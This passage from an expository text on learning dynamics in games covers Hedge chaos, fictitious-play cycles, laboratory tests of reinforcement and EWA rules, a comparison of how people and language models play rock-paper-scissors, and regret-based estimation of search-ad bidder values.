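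The reason is that the biological model limits how strongly drivers can react, however large the step η. It multiplies the ratio of drivers on the two roads by (1 + η·payoff of one)/(1 + η·payoff of the other), which never goes beyond the ratio of the payoffs. Hedge multiplies the ratio of drivers by exp(η × payoff difference), which has no such limit.

For the two roads, Hedge changes the log odds of the slow road by −η·(x − 0.3) each morning. This multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by roughly 1 − 0.21η, so the deviation shrinks if η is below about 9.5 and grows if η is above it.

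| Step η | Share of drivers on the slow road | Average trip in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Settles at 30% | 0.21 |
| 12 | Alternates between 54% and 6% | 0.27 |
| 20 | Repeats 87%, almost 0%, 3% | 0.37 |

At η = 15 the shares follow no obvious pattern. Starting from 7 per cent, they are 70, 1, 32, 27, 38, 16, 61, 1, 52, 4 and 67 per cent on the following mornings. At η = 20 most starting points end up in the cycle of three, but the rule is still chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke. Any continuous rule for a single number that has a cycle of three also has an uncountable set of starting points whose paths keep coming close together and drifting apart.

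These step sizes are far larger than the 0.105 that suits a Hedge player with 500 rounds. But multiplying all trip times by 100 has the same effect as multiplying η by 100, so growing congestion can make play unstable even if drivers keep the same small step size.

Chaos rules out forecasting traffic on a particular morning, but long-run averages can still be predictable. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, calculate these averages for a two-action congestion game under Hedge, using the distribution of states that typical starting points visit in the long run. The average share of drivers on the slow road is 30 per cent at every step size in the table, because the log odds stay within bounds and so their changes, −η·(x − 0.3), must average zero.

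The average trip takes 0.7x² + 0.3(1 − x)² hours, which equals 0.21 + (x − 0.3)². Since x averages 0.3 over time, its fluctuations lengthen the average trip by exactly the variance of x. A driver who always took the same road would average 0.21 hours, so the variance is also each driver's regret per round. In Bielawski and colleagues' analysis, some step sizes produce several possible long-run patterns, and the starting point determines which averages apply.

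### What preferences alone can predict

Economists often regard players' rankings of outcomes as more basic than the payoff numbers. A preference graph keeps only the rankings. It has a point for every combination of actions, and an arrow between two combinations wherever a single player would gain by switching from the first to the second. In game 37 the arrows form a cycle from (A, A) to (A, B) to (B, B) to (B, A) and back to (A, A). In the stag hunt, arrows lead into the two equilibria and none leads out.

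Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, ask how far this graph determines where learning goes. They study the same penalty-based family in continuous time and find that any stable set of strategies must be closed, meaning that no arrow leads from a combination inside it to one outside. If arrows connect every combination with every other, as in game 37, no set smaller than the whole game can attract play.

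Closedness is also sufficient when the set consists of all combinations of some actions for each player, which makes it a smaller game inside the larger one. Players who mix only those actions never leave the set, so closedness ensures that switching to an outside action lowers a player's payoff against every combination the opponents might play, and therefore against every mixture.

Other closed sets lack this protection. When a player switches actions, play may stay inside the set and bring a gain for some of the opponents' choices, but leave the set and bring a loss for others. Whether the switch raises the player's average payoff depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss, which the graph doesn't show. Two designers who turn the same ranking into different numerical rewards can therefore get different long-run behaviour from the same learners. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game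 with three players and two actions each in which play that starts near a closed set drifts away from it. They also give a condition on the payoffs, resilience to aggregate deviations, that guarantees the stability of any set of combinations that meets it.

### Cycles whose averages never reach equilibrium

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play need not converge. His game amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1 and both a loss and a tie pay 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time and each wins a third of the rounds. Under fictitious play, almost any other starting point leads to a cycle through the six combinations that are not ties. Every round of the cycle has a winner, so the players together earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at equilibrium.

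Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, determined which cycles of this kind are stable, meaning that play returns to them after a small disturbance. Between changes of action, the players' scores move in straight lines, so a full circuit acts on a small disturbance like a fixed matrix, whose eigenvalues determine whether the cycle is stable. A computer can test any proposed cycle quickly, but nobody has shown that it can always find a stable one quickly. The same cycles are stable under best-response dynamics (the continuous form of fictitious play) and the replicator equation, although the two rules react to payoffs very differently. If no arrows lead out of a cycle in the preference graph, it is always stable, whatever the sizes of the payoffs.

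Whether the averages converge depends on the length of the cycle. When play cycles through four combinations, as in game 37, the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström proved that in two-player games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the averages don't converge if fictitious play follows a longer cycle. Each lap takes longer than the one before because the growing record of past play takes more rounds to outweigh. If players give more weight to recent rounds, the laps stop lengthening and the average settles at the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP, which can be far from any equilibrium.

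### People in a stable and an unstable game

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, looked for this difference in the laboratory. They added a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. The table gives a player's payoffs, in experimental francs, in the unstable version.

| Own action | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Against Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
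| Rock | 90 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| Paper | 120 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Scissors | 0 | 120 | 90 | 20 |
| Dumb | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The stable version differs only in that ties between the first three actions pay 60 and wins pay 150. Both games have the same single equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time and each other action a sixth of the time, for an expected payoff of 45. In the unstable game, a win pays only 30 more than a tie while a loss pays 90 less, and under fictitious play the players spiral outward into a cycle of Rock, Paper and Scissors without Dumb. The frequency of Dumb should therefore show whether learning leads to the equilibrium or away from it. It should be near one half in the stable game and near zero in the unstable one.

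The researchers also varied the exchange rate, paying either $2 or $5 per 100 francs, because two theories predict different effects. In the logit equilibrium, players choose Dumb between 25 and 50 per cent of the time in both games, and more often when stakes are higher. Stochastic fictitious play predicts the same for the stable game. In the unstable game it predicts less Dumb at higher stakes if λ exceeds about 0.17 per franc. Below that level, noise makes the equilibrium stable even in the unstable game.

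The experiment had 144 subjects in twelve sessions, three for each combination of game and exchange rate. In each session, twelve people played 80 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each round. Before playing, they stated how likely they thought each of their partner's actions was, and they received a small payment for accuracy. After each round, they saw their partner's action and how often the whole group had chosen each action.

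| Treatment | Dumb over the whole session | Estimated long-run frequency of Dumb |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable game, high stakes | 26% | 22% |
| Unstable game, low stakes | 37% | 35% |
| Stable game, high stakes | 38% | 37% |
| Stable game, low stakes | 42% | 45% |

Subjects chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high stakes, as learning theory predicts. Nash equilibrium predicts no difference between the treatments, and the logit equilibrium predicts a difference in the opposite direction. Subjects' stated beliefs also fit learning theory. In the other three treatments, beliefs changed 20 to 27 per cent less from round to round in the second half of the session than in the first. In the unstable game with high stakes the reduction was only 2 per cent, as one would expect if beliefs were still cycling.

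The results support only the direction of the predicted effect. The frequency of Dumb never came near zero, and it rose over time in every treatment, including the unstable ones. Higher stakes also lowered it in the stable game, where learning theory predicts a rise, though that difference was not significant. In the unstable game, the difference between high and low stakes was borderline significant (p = 0.05, one-sided test).

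Cason and colleagues fitted experience-weighted attraction to the choices and estimated λ at 0.010 to 0.015 per franc, less than a tenth of the critical value. Letting the parameters vary between subjects raised the average λ to between 0.02 and 0.07, still well below the critical value. At such low values, theory predicts that play will look alike in the two games and that higher stakes will make Dumb more common, so the estimated rule cannot explain the one result that favours learning theory. The estimated weight on foregone payoffs was also close to zero, whereas fictitious play requires it to be 1.

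Yet subjects did respond to their beliefs. In the unstable game they chose Dumb 41 per cent of the time when it was the best reply to their stated beliefs, and 26 per cent of the time when it wasn't. But they seldom held beliefs for long under which Dumb was not the best reply, because the group's actual play gave them little reason to. Cason and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak response to payoffs. The differences between actions may not have been visible enough on the screen, which experiments with better feedback could test, or people may learn in ways too varied for a single formula to capture.

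## How well the rules predict people in the laboratory

Cason and colleagues found that individual choices responded only weakly to payoffs. But even crude rules predict average choices well.

### One rule, three games

Best shot, a third game Roth and Erev studied, has a perfect equilibrium that gives one side nearly everything, as their market and ultimatum games do. Player 1 decides how many units of a public good to provide. Player 2 sees this and then decides how many to provide, and both benefit from the larger of the two quantities. Each unit costs its provider 82 cents. The first unit is worth $1.00 to each player, the second 95 cents, and each further unit 5 cents less than the one before. If player 1 provides nothing, player 2 does best to provide four units, because the fifth is worth only 80 cents. Player 1 then earns $3.70 and player 2 earns 42 cents.

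Subjects played ten rounds, each against a new opponent, and this lopsided outcome was the most common by the tenth. The learning rule also moves towards it, because player 1 has a strong incentive to provide nothing. Doing so earns player 1 $3.70 when player 2 provides four units, while providing four units earns player 1 at most 42 cents. Player 2's incentive to provide four units is much weaker. When player 1 provides nothing, player 2 earns 42 cents by providing four units, 31 cents by providing two, and nothing by providing none. Roth and Erev started their simulations from the subjects' choices in the first two rounds. Player 1's probability of providing nothing rose from 59 per cent to 78 per cent by round 10 and 93 per cent by round 100. Player 2's probability of answering with four units rose only from 53 to 64 per cent.

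In the market game, a buyer who is outbid earns nothing, so the losing bid gains no score. The simulated buyers, who also learned from the announced winning price, nearly all converged on the highest possible price, but more slowly than people did. By round 10, between 40 and 70 per cent of real bids were at that price, depending on the country, compared with 38 per cent of simulated bids for Israel and 8 per cent for the United States. Both simulated figures were above 60 per cent by round 100.

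The ultimatum game is different because responders reject high demands often enough to make them poor choices for proposers, as the first two rounds in Israel and Slovenia show. The table gives demands on a scale where the players divide 10.

| Demand | Israel: share of proposers | Israel: average payoff | Slovenia: share of proposers | Slovenia: average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 4.5 | 60% | 4.0 |
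| 6 | 28% | 5.6 | 20% | 5.0 |
| 7 | 12% | 4.0 | 13% | 3.5 |

A demand of 6 paid best in both countries. Demands near the equilibrium of 9 paid much less, and a demand of 9 earned only 2.6 on average in Israel. The countries differed in how large a head start the even split, a demand of 5, had. Under the basic rule, if responders kept to their early behaviour, 6 would overtake 5 after about six rounds in Israel and after several hundred in Slovenia. In the full simulations, where responders learn too, the most common demand moved from 5 to 6 by about round 4 in Israel but was usually still 5 after 1,000 rounds in Slovenia. The subjects' most common demand also rose to 6 in Israel and stayed at 5 in Slovenia.

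The rule reproduces the growing gap between countries without assuming anything about national character, but it takes the initial gap as given. Similarly, it reproduces an effect of information in the best shot game by starting from the differences in first-round play. In one version of the game, subjects knew that both players had the same payoff table, while in the other they knew only their own payoffs. Those with full information learned faster, and every player 1 among them had learned to provide nothing before round 10. The rule never uses the other player's payoffs, yet its simulated players also learned faster in the full-information version, because that group started closer to equilibrium. In the first round, 59 per cent of the informed player 1s provided nothing, against only 33 per cent of the less informed ones. Roth and Erev conclude that knowing the other player's payoffs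 may mainly change how people play in the first round.

The simulations match the subjects less closely for player 2. With partial information, simulated player 2s answered zero with four units only 18 per cent of the time at round 10. That looks low, since this reply produced the most common outcome among the subjects.

### From chosen games to random ones

Learning is slow in games with mixed equilibria, so ten rounds reveal little about it. Erev and Roth's 1998 paper collected all the experiments they could find in which subjects played a game with a single, mixed equilibrium for at least 100 rounds, and added a new one. They fitted learning rules to each experiment and then, as a harder test, predicted each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. Even a reinforcement rule with one parameter consistently outperformed the equilibrium prediction. Adding forgetting and experimentation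 improved the predictions, as did letting players respond to beliefs, as in stochastic fictitious play.

Erev and colleagues later pointed out that the games in the collection had not been drawn at random, and that equilibrium predicted much worse in the games some experimenters had chosen than in the games others had chosen. The comparison therefore could not show how well either theory predicts on average.

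The usual statistical tests cannot show how closely a learning rule predicts play, because with enough data they can reject any of the rules. The same problem arose in testing equilibrium. Barry O'Neill reported in 1987 that subjects in one game played close to equilibrium. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data and rejected the equilibrium hypothesis, and O'Neill answered that a theory can be close without being exactly right.

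Erev and colleagues used forty random games to address both problems. They drew the four winning probabilities at random and kept the games with a unique mixed equilibrium. They estimated the learning rules' parameters from thirty of the games, each played by one pair. They then used the rules to predict how often each player would choose A in the other ten, which included game 37. Nine pairs played each of these ten games, three pairs each in Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh.

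### How many pairs a theory is worth

The researchers judged the theory's predictions by the number of pairs one would have to watch playing a new game before their average behavior predicted the next pair's as well as the theory does. They call this the equivalent number of observations, or ENO.

Suppose pairs playing the same game differ in how often they choose A, with variance S². The average of m earlier pairs misses the next pair by an expected squared error of S² + S²/m, because the next pair varies and the average itself is imprecise. A theory whose prediction differs from the true average by b has an expected squared error of M = S² + b². The two are equally good when S²/m = b², so

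ENO = S² / (M − S²)

In the first 100 rounds of the ten games, S² was 0.0320, so pairs typically differed from their game's average by 18 percentage points. The reinforcement rule, which averages realised payoffs and chooses by the logit rule, had a squared error of 0.0329 and an ENO of 0.0320/0.0009, or about 37. The equilibrium prediction had an error of 0.0750 and an ENO of 0.74. The reinforcement rule therefore missed the true average by about 3 percentage points, and equilibrium missed by about 21.

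| Prediction | Parameters | All 500 rounds | First 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 2 | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Normalised reinforcement | 2 | 14.0 | 37.8 | 25.2 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 2 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Normalised fictitious play | 2 | 13.6 | 7.1 | 107.1 |
| Experience-weighted attraction | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
| Impulse balance equilibrium | 1 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 31.1 |
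| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

*Equivalent number of observations in the ten games. The normalised rules divide payoff sensitivity by a measure of how much the player's payoffs vary.*

Every learning rule predicted play better than equilibrium in every period. Reinforcement did so without using the opponent's actions, even though the subjects saw them. Equilibrium predictions improved as subjects gained experience, but after 400 rounds they were still less accurate than predictions based on watching two pairs play.

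The ENO can also be used to weight a rule's prediction against observed data. Someone who has watched nine pairs should give the reinforcement rule's prediction for the first 100 rounds a weight of 37.4/(37.4 + 9), or about 81 per cent. The equilibrium prediction would get a weight of 8 per cent.

The differences among the learning rules are less certain than the gap between the rules and equilibrium, because a tiny change in M changes the ENO greatly when M is close to S². Normalised fictitious play had an ENO of 107 in the last 100 rounds, with an M of 0.0387 and an S² of about 0.0384. An M of 0.0392 would have given an ENO of 45. With parameters taken from an earlier study of individual choices, the same rule had an ENO of 12.5, about the same as plain reinforcement. The researchers attribute the rule's poor start to a simplification. To save a parameter, they made it adjust its scores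 and its measure of payoff variability at the same speed. They say that adjusting the variability measure more slowly would give a high ENO in both periods.

EWA fitted the thirty estimation games better than any other rule but predicted the ten new games slightly worse than similar rules with fewer parameters. This pattern usually means that a rule is flexible enough to fit some of the noise.

### Game 37, hundred by hundred

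| Rounds | Player 1 plays A | Player 2 plays A | Closest logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 35% | 45% | λ = 3.5 |
| 101–200 | 32% | 53% | λ ≈ 5 |
| 201–300 | 27% | 52% | λ ≈ 7 |
| 301–400 | 28% | 54% | λ ≈ 7 |
| 401–500 | 26% | 57% | λ ≈ 9 |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 85% | |

In the first 100 rounds, the logit equilibrium at λ = 3.5 matches both players' choice frequencies to within a percentage point. Both players then move towards the Nash equilibrium. Player 1 nearly reaches it, while player 2 moves slowly and stays far below it. At the rate of the last 400 rounds, player 2 would need a couple of thousand more rounds to reach 85 per cent.

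A payoff-driven rule should produce player 2's slowness. When player 1 plays A about 30 per cent of the time, player 2 wins only about 4 percentage points more often with B than with A. The scores of a reinforcement learner that puts a weight of 0.25 on the latest payoff fluctuate by about 14 points, which largely hides this gap, so the learner splits its choices nearly evenly.

Player 2's drift toward A is odder. Player 1 played A more than 22 per cent of the time at every stage, so B was slightly the better reply, yet player 2 came to play A more than half the time. A logit reply to player 1's average choices would have player 2 play A at most half the time. But there were only nine pairs, and the standard error of the final 57 per cent, using the variance for all ten games, is about 6.5 points, so the excess over one half may be chance. The shortfall from 85 per cent is more than four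 standard errors.

Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura's impulse balance equilibrium does well here. After each round, a player feels an impulse to switch if the other action would have paid more, and play settles where the expected impulses in the two directions balance. Shortfalls below the payoff the player could have guaranteed weigh more than gains above it. With Erev and colleagues' estimate of that extra weight (1.5), the model predicts 17 per cent for player 1 and 61 per cent for player 2.

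### A static rival

A learning rule may predict averages well because of its logit choice rule and not because of the learning. To check this in the ten games, the next table compares the subjects' choices over all 500 rounds with the Nash equilibrium and the logit equilibrium, using λ = 5 in every game. Both equilibria are calculated from the winning probabilities.

| Game | Subjects (player 1, player 2) | Nash | Logit, λ = 5 |
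|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 59, 32 | 49, 16 | 67, 33 |
| 32 | 84, 36 | 99, 79 | 81, 36 |
| 33 | 58, 22 | 23, 13 | 58, 22 |
| 34 | 27, 50 | 39, 45 | 47, 53 |
| 35 | 38, 32 | 47, 21 | 35, 33 |
| 36 | 64, 41 | 83, 67 | 65, 40 |
| 37 | 30, 52 | 22, 85 | 29, 46 |
| 38 | 40, 22 | 23, 26 | 52, 28 |
| 39 | 56, 45 | 65, 51 | 60, 43 |
| 40 | 32, 20 | 24, 33 | 45, 29 |

*Percentage of rounds in which each player chose A.*

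Three of the twenty roles (player 2 in games 32 and 37, and player 1 in game 33) account for about 60 per cent of equilibrium's total squared error. In game 32, for example, player 1 wins 73 or 74 per cent of the time with A and 87 or 20 per cent with B, depending on player 2's action. In equilibrium, player 1 plays B in only one or two rounds out of a hundred, which is just enough to make player 2 indifferent between A and B. The people playing as player 1 chose B in 16 per cent of rounds. Player 2 then wins 35 per cent of rounds with B and only 25 per cent with A, and so does better to play mostly B than to follow the equilibrium. A small amount of noise in player 1's choices thus moves player 2's choices more than 40 percentage points from equilibrium.

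The logit equilibrium builds in that noise, and its ENO over the 500 rounds is about 13, level with the reinforcement rule. This somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the value of 5 came from game 37 itself. In games 34, 38 and 40, player 1 chose A much less often than it predicts. In each of these games, B guaranteed player 1 a higher minimum chance of winning, a kind of safety that impulse balance equilibrium takes into account. Still, session averages alone are weak evidence that subjects learn by any particular rule. They mostly show that people respond to payoffs noisily and that their opponents respond to the noise. A learning rule has to be judged by how well it predicts the path of play over time, which is the source of reinforcement's lead in the first 100 rounds.

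### The weight on foregone payoffs

To find out which parts of the EWA formula are needed to describe people's choices, Camerer and Ho estimated its parameters on part of each of three data sets and predicted the rest. In the published version of their paper, the weight on foregone payoffs, δ, was about 0.5; the share of old scores that players keep, φ, was between 0.8 and 1; and the other decay rate, ρ, ranged from 0 to φ. The data generally rejected both pure reinforcement (δ = 0) and pure belief learning (δ = 1 with ρ = φ), although belief models did better in some constant-sum games. In an earlier version, reinforcement models often fitted the estimation data better than belief models but predicted the held-out data worse.

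Erev and colleagues' random games gave quite different estimates, with δ = 0.3 and φ = 0.2, so an old score loses 96 per cent of its weight after two rounds.

The two groups also mean different things by success. Camerer and Ho treat the rejection of the special cases as a finding about how people learn, since it implies that people respond to payoffs they missed, though less than to payoffs they received. Erev and colleagues reply, in effect, that all these models are false and will be rejected given enough data, so what matters is how accurately each predicts new data. By that standard, the richer EWA formula predicted no better in their games. Ho and colleagues respond to the criticism that EWA is too flexible with a self-tuning version that has only one parameter to estimate. Neither argument settles the other side's question, because a formula can describe the learning process more faithfully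 and still predict averages no better, particularly in games where the average depends little on the details of the process.

### Rules that are hard to tell apart

Timothy Salmon found in 2001 that experimental data have little power to distinguish between learning models. Theory gives reason to expect this, since reinforcement and stochastic fictitious play change behavior in much the same way on average. Fudenberg and Levine gave Salmon's finding as one reason for leaving such comparisons out of their review.

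In the random games, two very different versions of EWA predicted late play almost equally well. When Erev and colleagues fixed φ at 1, so that players never forget, the estimate of δ rose from 0.3 to 0.9. The unrestricted estimates describe a player who forgets almost at once and gives foregone payoffs less than a third of full weight, while the restricted ones describe a player with perfect memory who counts foregone payoffs nearly in full. Their squared errors in the last 100 rounds of the ten new games were 0.0408 and 0.0411, respectively. The first 100 rounds separate them better, with ENOs of 7.0 and 3.8, but hardly enough to settle how people think.

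Erev and colleagues obtained similar results with many other learning rules. They add that the rules differ much more when players get limited feedback or face rare, large payoffs, so such tasks are better for telling the rules apart.

Another approach is to have people play against a computer that follows the rule. If the rule captured people fully, subjects would play against the program just as they play against another person, and any difference would point to what the rule lacks. Experimenters have tried this with Roth and Erev's model and with EWA. Both models, when fitted, have long memories, so their choice probabilities change smoothly from round to round, and the program responds only mildly even after detecting an opportunity to exploit its opponent.

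A more troubling problem is that people differ. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) showed that when players' true parameters vary, estimating one set of parameters for everybody can strongly favour reinforcement over belief learning. Suppose half the subjects choose A 80 per cent of the time, the other half choose it 20 per cent of the time, and nobody learns anything. Across all subjects, A and B are equally common, but a subject who has just chosen A will choose it again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An analyst who assumes that all subjects are alike sees a tendency to repeat the last choice and can easily attribute it to a positive payoff from that choice. The estimate of δ, the weight on forgone payoffs, then falls even though no payoff has reinforced anything.

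The remedy is to let the parameters vary between people. Ho, Wang and Camerer estimated them separately for each player and still found two groups that matched neither pure rule, so the mixture of reinforcement and foregone payoffs doesn't seem to come only from pooling. But a single player's choices contain little information about five parameters. James Bland's chapter *Application: Experience-Weighted Attraction* recommends a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's parameters together with their distribution in the group. This makes the individual estimates more stable. Many older estimates come from pooled data, and their low values of δ may need to be revised upwards.

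### Asking people what they believe

These comparisons also put belief learning at a disadvantage, because researchers cannot observe a player's beliefs and usually substitute a formula based on the opponent's past actions. If the formula is wrong, a belief model will fit badly even when people do act on beliefs.

Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter measured subjects' beliefs by asking for them. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets* uses data from subjects who played a constant-sum game with two actions each for 60 rounds, against either a fixed opponent or a new one each round. Before each choice, subjects stated how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was, and a quadratic scoring rule paid them for accuracy. Under such a rule, a subject who gives the opponent's action A a probability b loses (1 − b)² if the opponent plays A and b² otherwise. Someone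 who believes the probability of A is 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty, so the rule rewards honest reports.

A logit response to these stated beliefs fitted the subjects' choices better than either reinforcement or EWA. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the stated-beliefs model gets new information from the subject just before every choice, while the other two use only the record of past play. The stated-beliefs model doesn't explain where the beliefs come from, so it can't predict how anyone will play a new game. Asking for beliefs can also change the choices one wants to explain, as it did in Camerer and colleagues' example. A defender of belief learning could reply that this is less likely in constant-sum games with two actions, since the players have no dominant action to overlook.

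### Teaching and longer plans

All the rules so far respond only to past play. A player who raises the score of whatever earned a high payoff never takes an unprofitable action now to change what the opponent will do later. This omission matters little in constant-sum games such as game 37, because a player who steers a learner there gains no more than the learner's regret. It matters more in other games.

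In the earlier stag hunt, each player earns 4 if both hunt stag, 1 for hunting stag alone and 3 for hunting hare. Suppose player 2 learns by fictitious play, starts as if it had seen five stags and five hares, and hunts stag only once it puts the probability of stag above two thirds. If player 1 always hunts stag, it earns 2 less per round than it would from hare for the first six rounds. By then player 2's record shows 11 stags in 16, so it switches to stag. From round 7 on, player 1 earns 1 more per round than it would from hare, and by the end of round 18 it has made up its loss. Teaching a partner this way is therefore worthwhile in a long game with a fixed partner, but if partners change every round, the teacher takes the loss and other players get the benefit.

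An ordinary EWA learner in player 1's position would give up on stag after three bad rounds. Camerer, Ho and Chong therefore extended EWA to include sophisticated players, who expect others to learn and choose their own actions accordingly. In the extended model, the outcome of the repeated stag hunt depends on how many players are sophisticated and how long partners stay together, neither of which is in the basic formula.

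The rules also usually keep scores for single actions. Roth and Erev justify this for their three games on the grounds that opponents changed every round, and they expect to need richer strategies when the same players meet repeatedly. They note that even rats in a T-shaped maze initially tend to alternate between the arms, a strategy that spans more than one trial.

In Bereby-Meyer and Roth's ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, subjects learned to cooperate early in a match and to defect near its end when payoffs were deterministic. A rule that keeps one score for cooperating and one for defecting can't learn this pattern, because it can only become more or less cooperative overall. To learn it, the rule needs scores for plans, such as cooperating until the partner defects or until round 8, whichever comes first.

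Christos Ioannou and Julian Romero adapted belief-based rules so that players score whole repeated-game strategies instead of single actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two other games, the adapted rules came substantially closer to subjects' behaviour than the originals. Scoring strategies is difficult because the number of possible strategies grows very rapidly with the length of the match, and because two strategies can produce identical play for many rounds, so the payoffs give little indication of which one to credit.

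Drew Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) simplified the modeling of repeated prisoner's dilemmas by assuming that learning affects only the first round of each match. In later rounds, players in their model respond to the previous round's outcome in a way that doesn't change with experience. The model predicted cooperation in new sessions at least as well as models with more parameters and machine-learning methods that are harder to interpret. If this is right, people mainly learn whether to cooperate in the first round, and much of what looks like learning within a match is a fixed way of reacting to the partner.

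### Letting a program search for the rule

Researchers devised all these models themselves, but in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used a search procedure to propose the rules. Their data on people come from an earlier experiment by Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of fifteen computer opponents, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Seven opponents followed a fixed pattern 90 per cent of the time, such as moving from rock to paper to scissors. The other eight used a record of the subject's habits to predict the next move and played to beat it.

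The researchers then had four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B) play the same games. Each model played 20 games against each opponent and made 90,000 choices. In every round, the model received the rules and the full history and returned one move.

The search tool, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to write and revise short programs. Each program has at most ten adjustable parameters and uses the last round's moves and payoff to compute a probability for each possible next move. The tool kept programs that were short, simple and good at predicting held-out games. For each kind of player, the researchers then picked the simplest program whose predictive score was within 0.005 of the best.

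They compared the results with Nash play, a neural network, and a version of sophisticated EWA that keeps separate scores for every sequence of moves in the last two rounds. The discovered programs predicted better than this EWA in all five data sets, and about as well as the neural network on the human data. This EWA had little data for learning most of its scores, though, because two rounds of rock-paper-scissors have 81 possible histories and a 300-round game visits each fewer than four times on average.

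The simplest program that predicts people well resembles the standard reward-based learning rules. It keeps a score for each action, moves the score towards the payoff received, and chooses by the logit rule. Scores depend on the player's own previous move and on how often the opponent has recently played each action, and old scores fade. The learning rate differs between payoffs that are better and worse than expected. The program also tends to repeat its last move, and it chooses more randomly after a surprising payoff, much as Erev and colleagues' normalised rules do when payoffs vary. It learns only from the payoff received, which corresponds to δ = 0, although subjects saw both moves and could easily work out what their other actions would have earned.

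| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Updates actions not taken |
|---|---|---|
| People | How often it plays each move | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Which move follows which | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | Which move follows each pair of moves | Yes |

An opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one, but tracking which move follows which reveals the cycle within a few rounds. This fits the results of play, in which the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and found the opponents' patterns sooner, although people eventually won at similar rates against the simpler opponents. Against the three most complex fixed-pattern opponents, people won about as often as chance, and the two hardest adaptive opponents beat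 people more often than they would have beaten a random player. Programs written to model people predicted the language models significantly worse than programs written to model the language models did, and the reverse was also true.

Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that predict behaviour well, and don't claim that people carry out such computations. Their finding that people ignore foregone payoffs needs particular care because they fitted one set of parameters to all the subjects, and Wilcox found a bias towards reinforcement when this is done. They pooled the subjects because most played only one game, whereas each language-model data set comes from a single model playing every game. Variety among the people may therefore explain some of the difference between people and machines in the last column of the table.

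## Bidders, pricing software and language models

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can use them to test a learning rule. Outside the laboratory, an analyst usually sees what players do but not what they earn. The analyst can instead assume that the players learn reasonably well and work out which payoffs would make their choices sensible.

### What bids reveal if regret is small

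A search engine auctions its advertising positions each time somebody searches. In the generalised second-price auction, it ranks advertisers by their bids, adjusted for the quality of the ad, and charges each one for every click at the lowest bid that would have kept its position. An advertiser can gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it, because a slightly lower position may cost much less. The search engine sees the bids but not what a click is worth to each advertiser.

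Economists usually infer these values by assuming an equilibrium, in which every bid is a best reply to the others. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that each advertiser has small regret. The advertiser may use any learning rule and may hold mistaken beliefs about its competitors.

The search engine knows the auction rules and every bid, so it can rerun the recorded auctions with one fixed bid in place of the advertiser's actual bids. This shows how many extra clicks the fixed bid would have brought and how much extra it would have cost. If a click is worth v and the advertiser's regret is at most r, every alternative bid must satisfy

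v × extra clicks ≤ extra cost + r

An alternative that brings more clicks sets an upper limit on v, because a higher value would have made the extra clicks worth buying. An alternative that brings fewer clicks sets a lower limit. Suppose the reruns give these results for two advertisers, per 100 searches:

| | Actual bids | Lower fixed bid | Higher fixed bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 10 clicks, $8 | 6 clicks, $4 | 14 clicks, $14 |
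| Advertiser 2 | 10 clicks, $10 | 6 clicks, $4 | 14 clicks, $15 |

If advertiser 1 has no regret, the higher bid implies 4v ≤ 6 and the lower bid implies −4v ≤ −4, so a click is worth between $1.00 and $1.50. Allowing a regret of $1 widens the range to $0.75–$1.75. For advertiser 2, the lower bid implies a value of at least $1.50 and the higher bid a value of at most $1.25, so no value is consistent with zero regret. The two limits meet at $1.375 when the regret r reaches $0.50. Advertiser 2 may have this regret because, for example, it raised its bid when clicks were expensive.

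The full result is a set of pairs (v, r), in which the range of v widens as r grows. To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value that gives the smallest regret as a share of the best fixed bid's payoff. For advertiser 2 that is again $1.375, with a regret of 12 per cent. Because the method picks the value that minimises regret, the advertiser's true regret may be higher, and a low figure is only weak evidence that advertisers learn well.

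The researchers applied the method to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's search engine Bing. These accounts changed their bids up to several times an hour, which suggests that software set the bids. In a typical account, about 30 per cent of the ads had an estimated regret of almost zero or below, and the rest had regrets spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. The average bid was about 60 per cent of the estimated value. Nobody outside the companies knew the true values, so the researchers could not check the estimates.

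### Testing the estimates against known values

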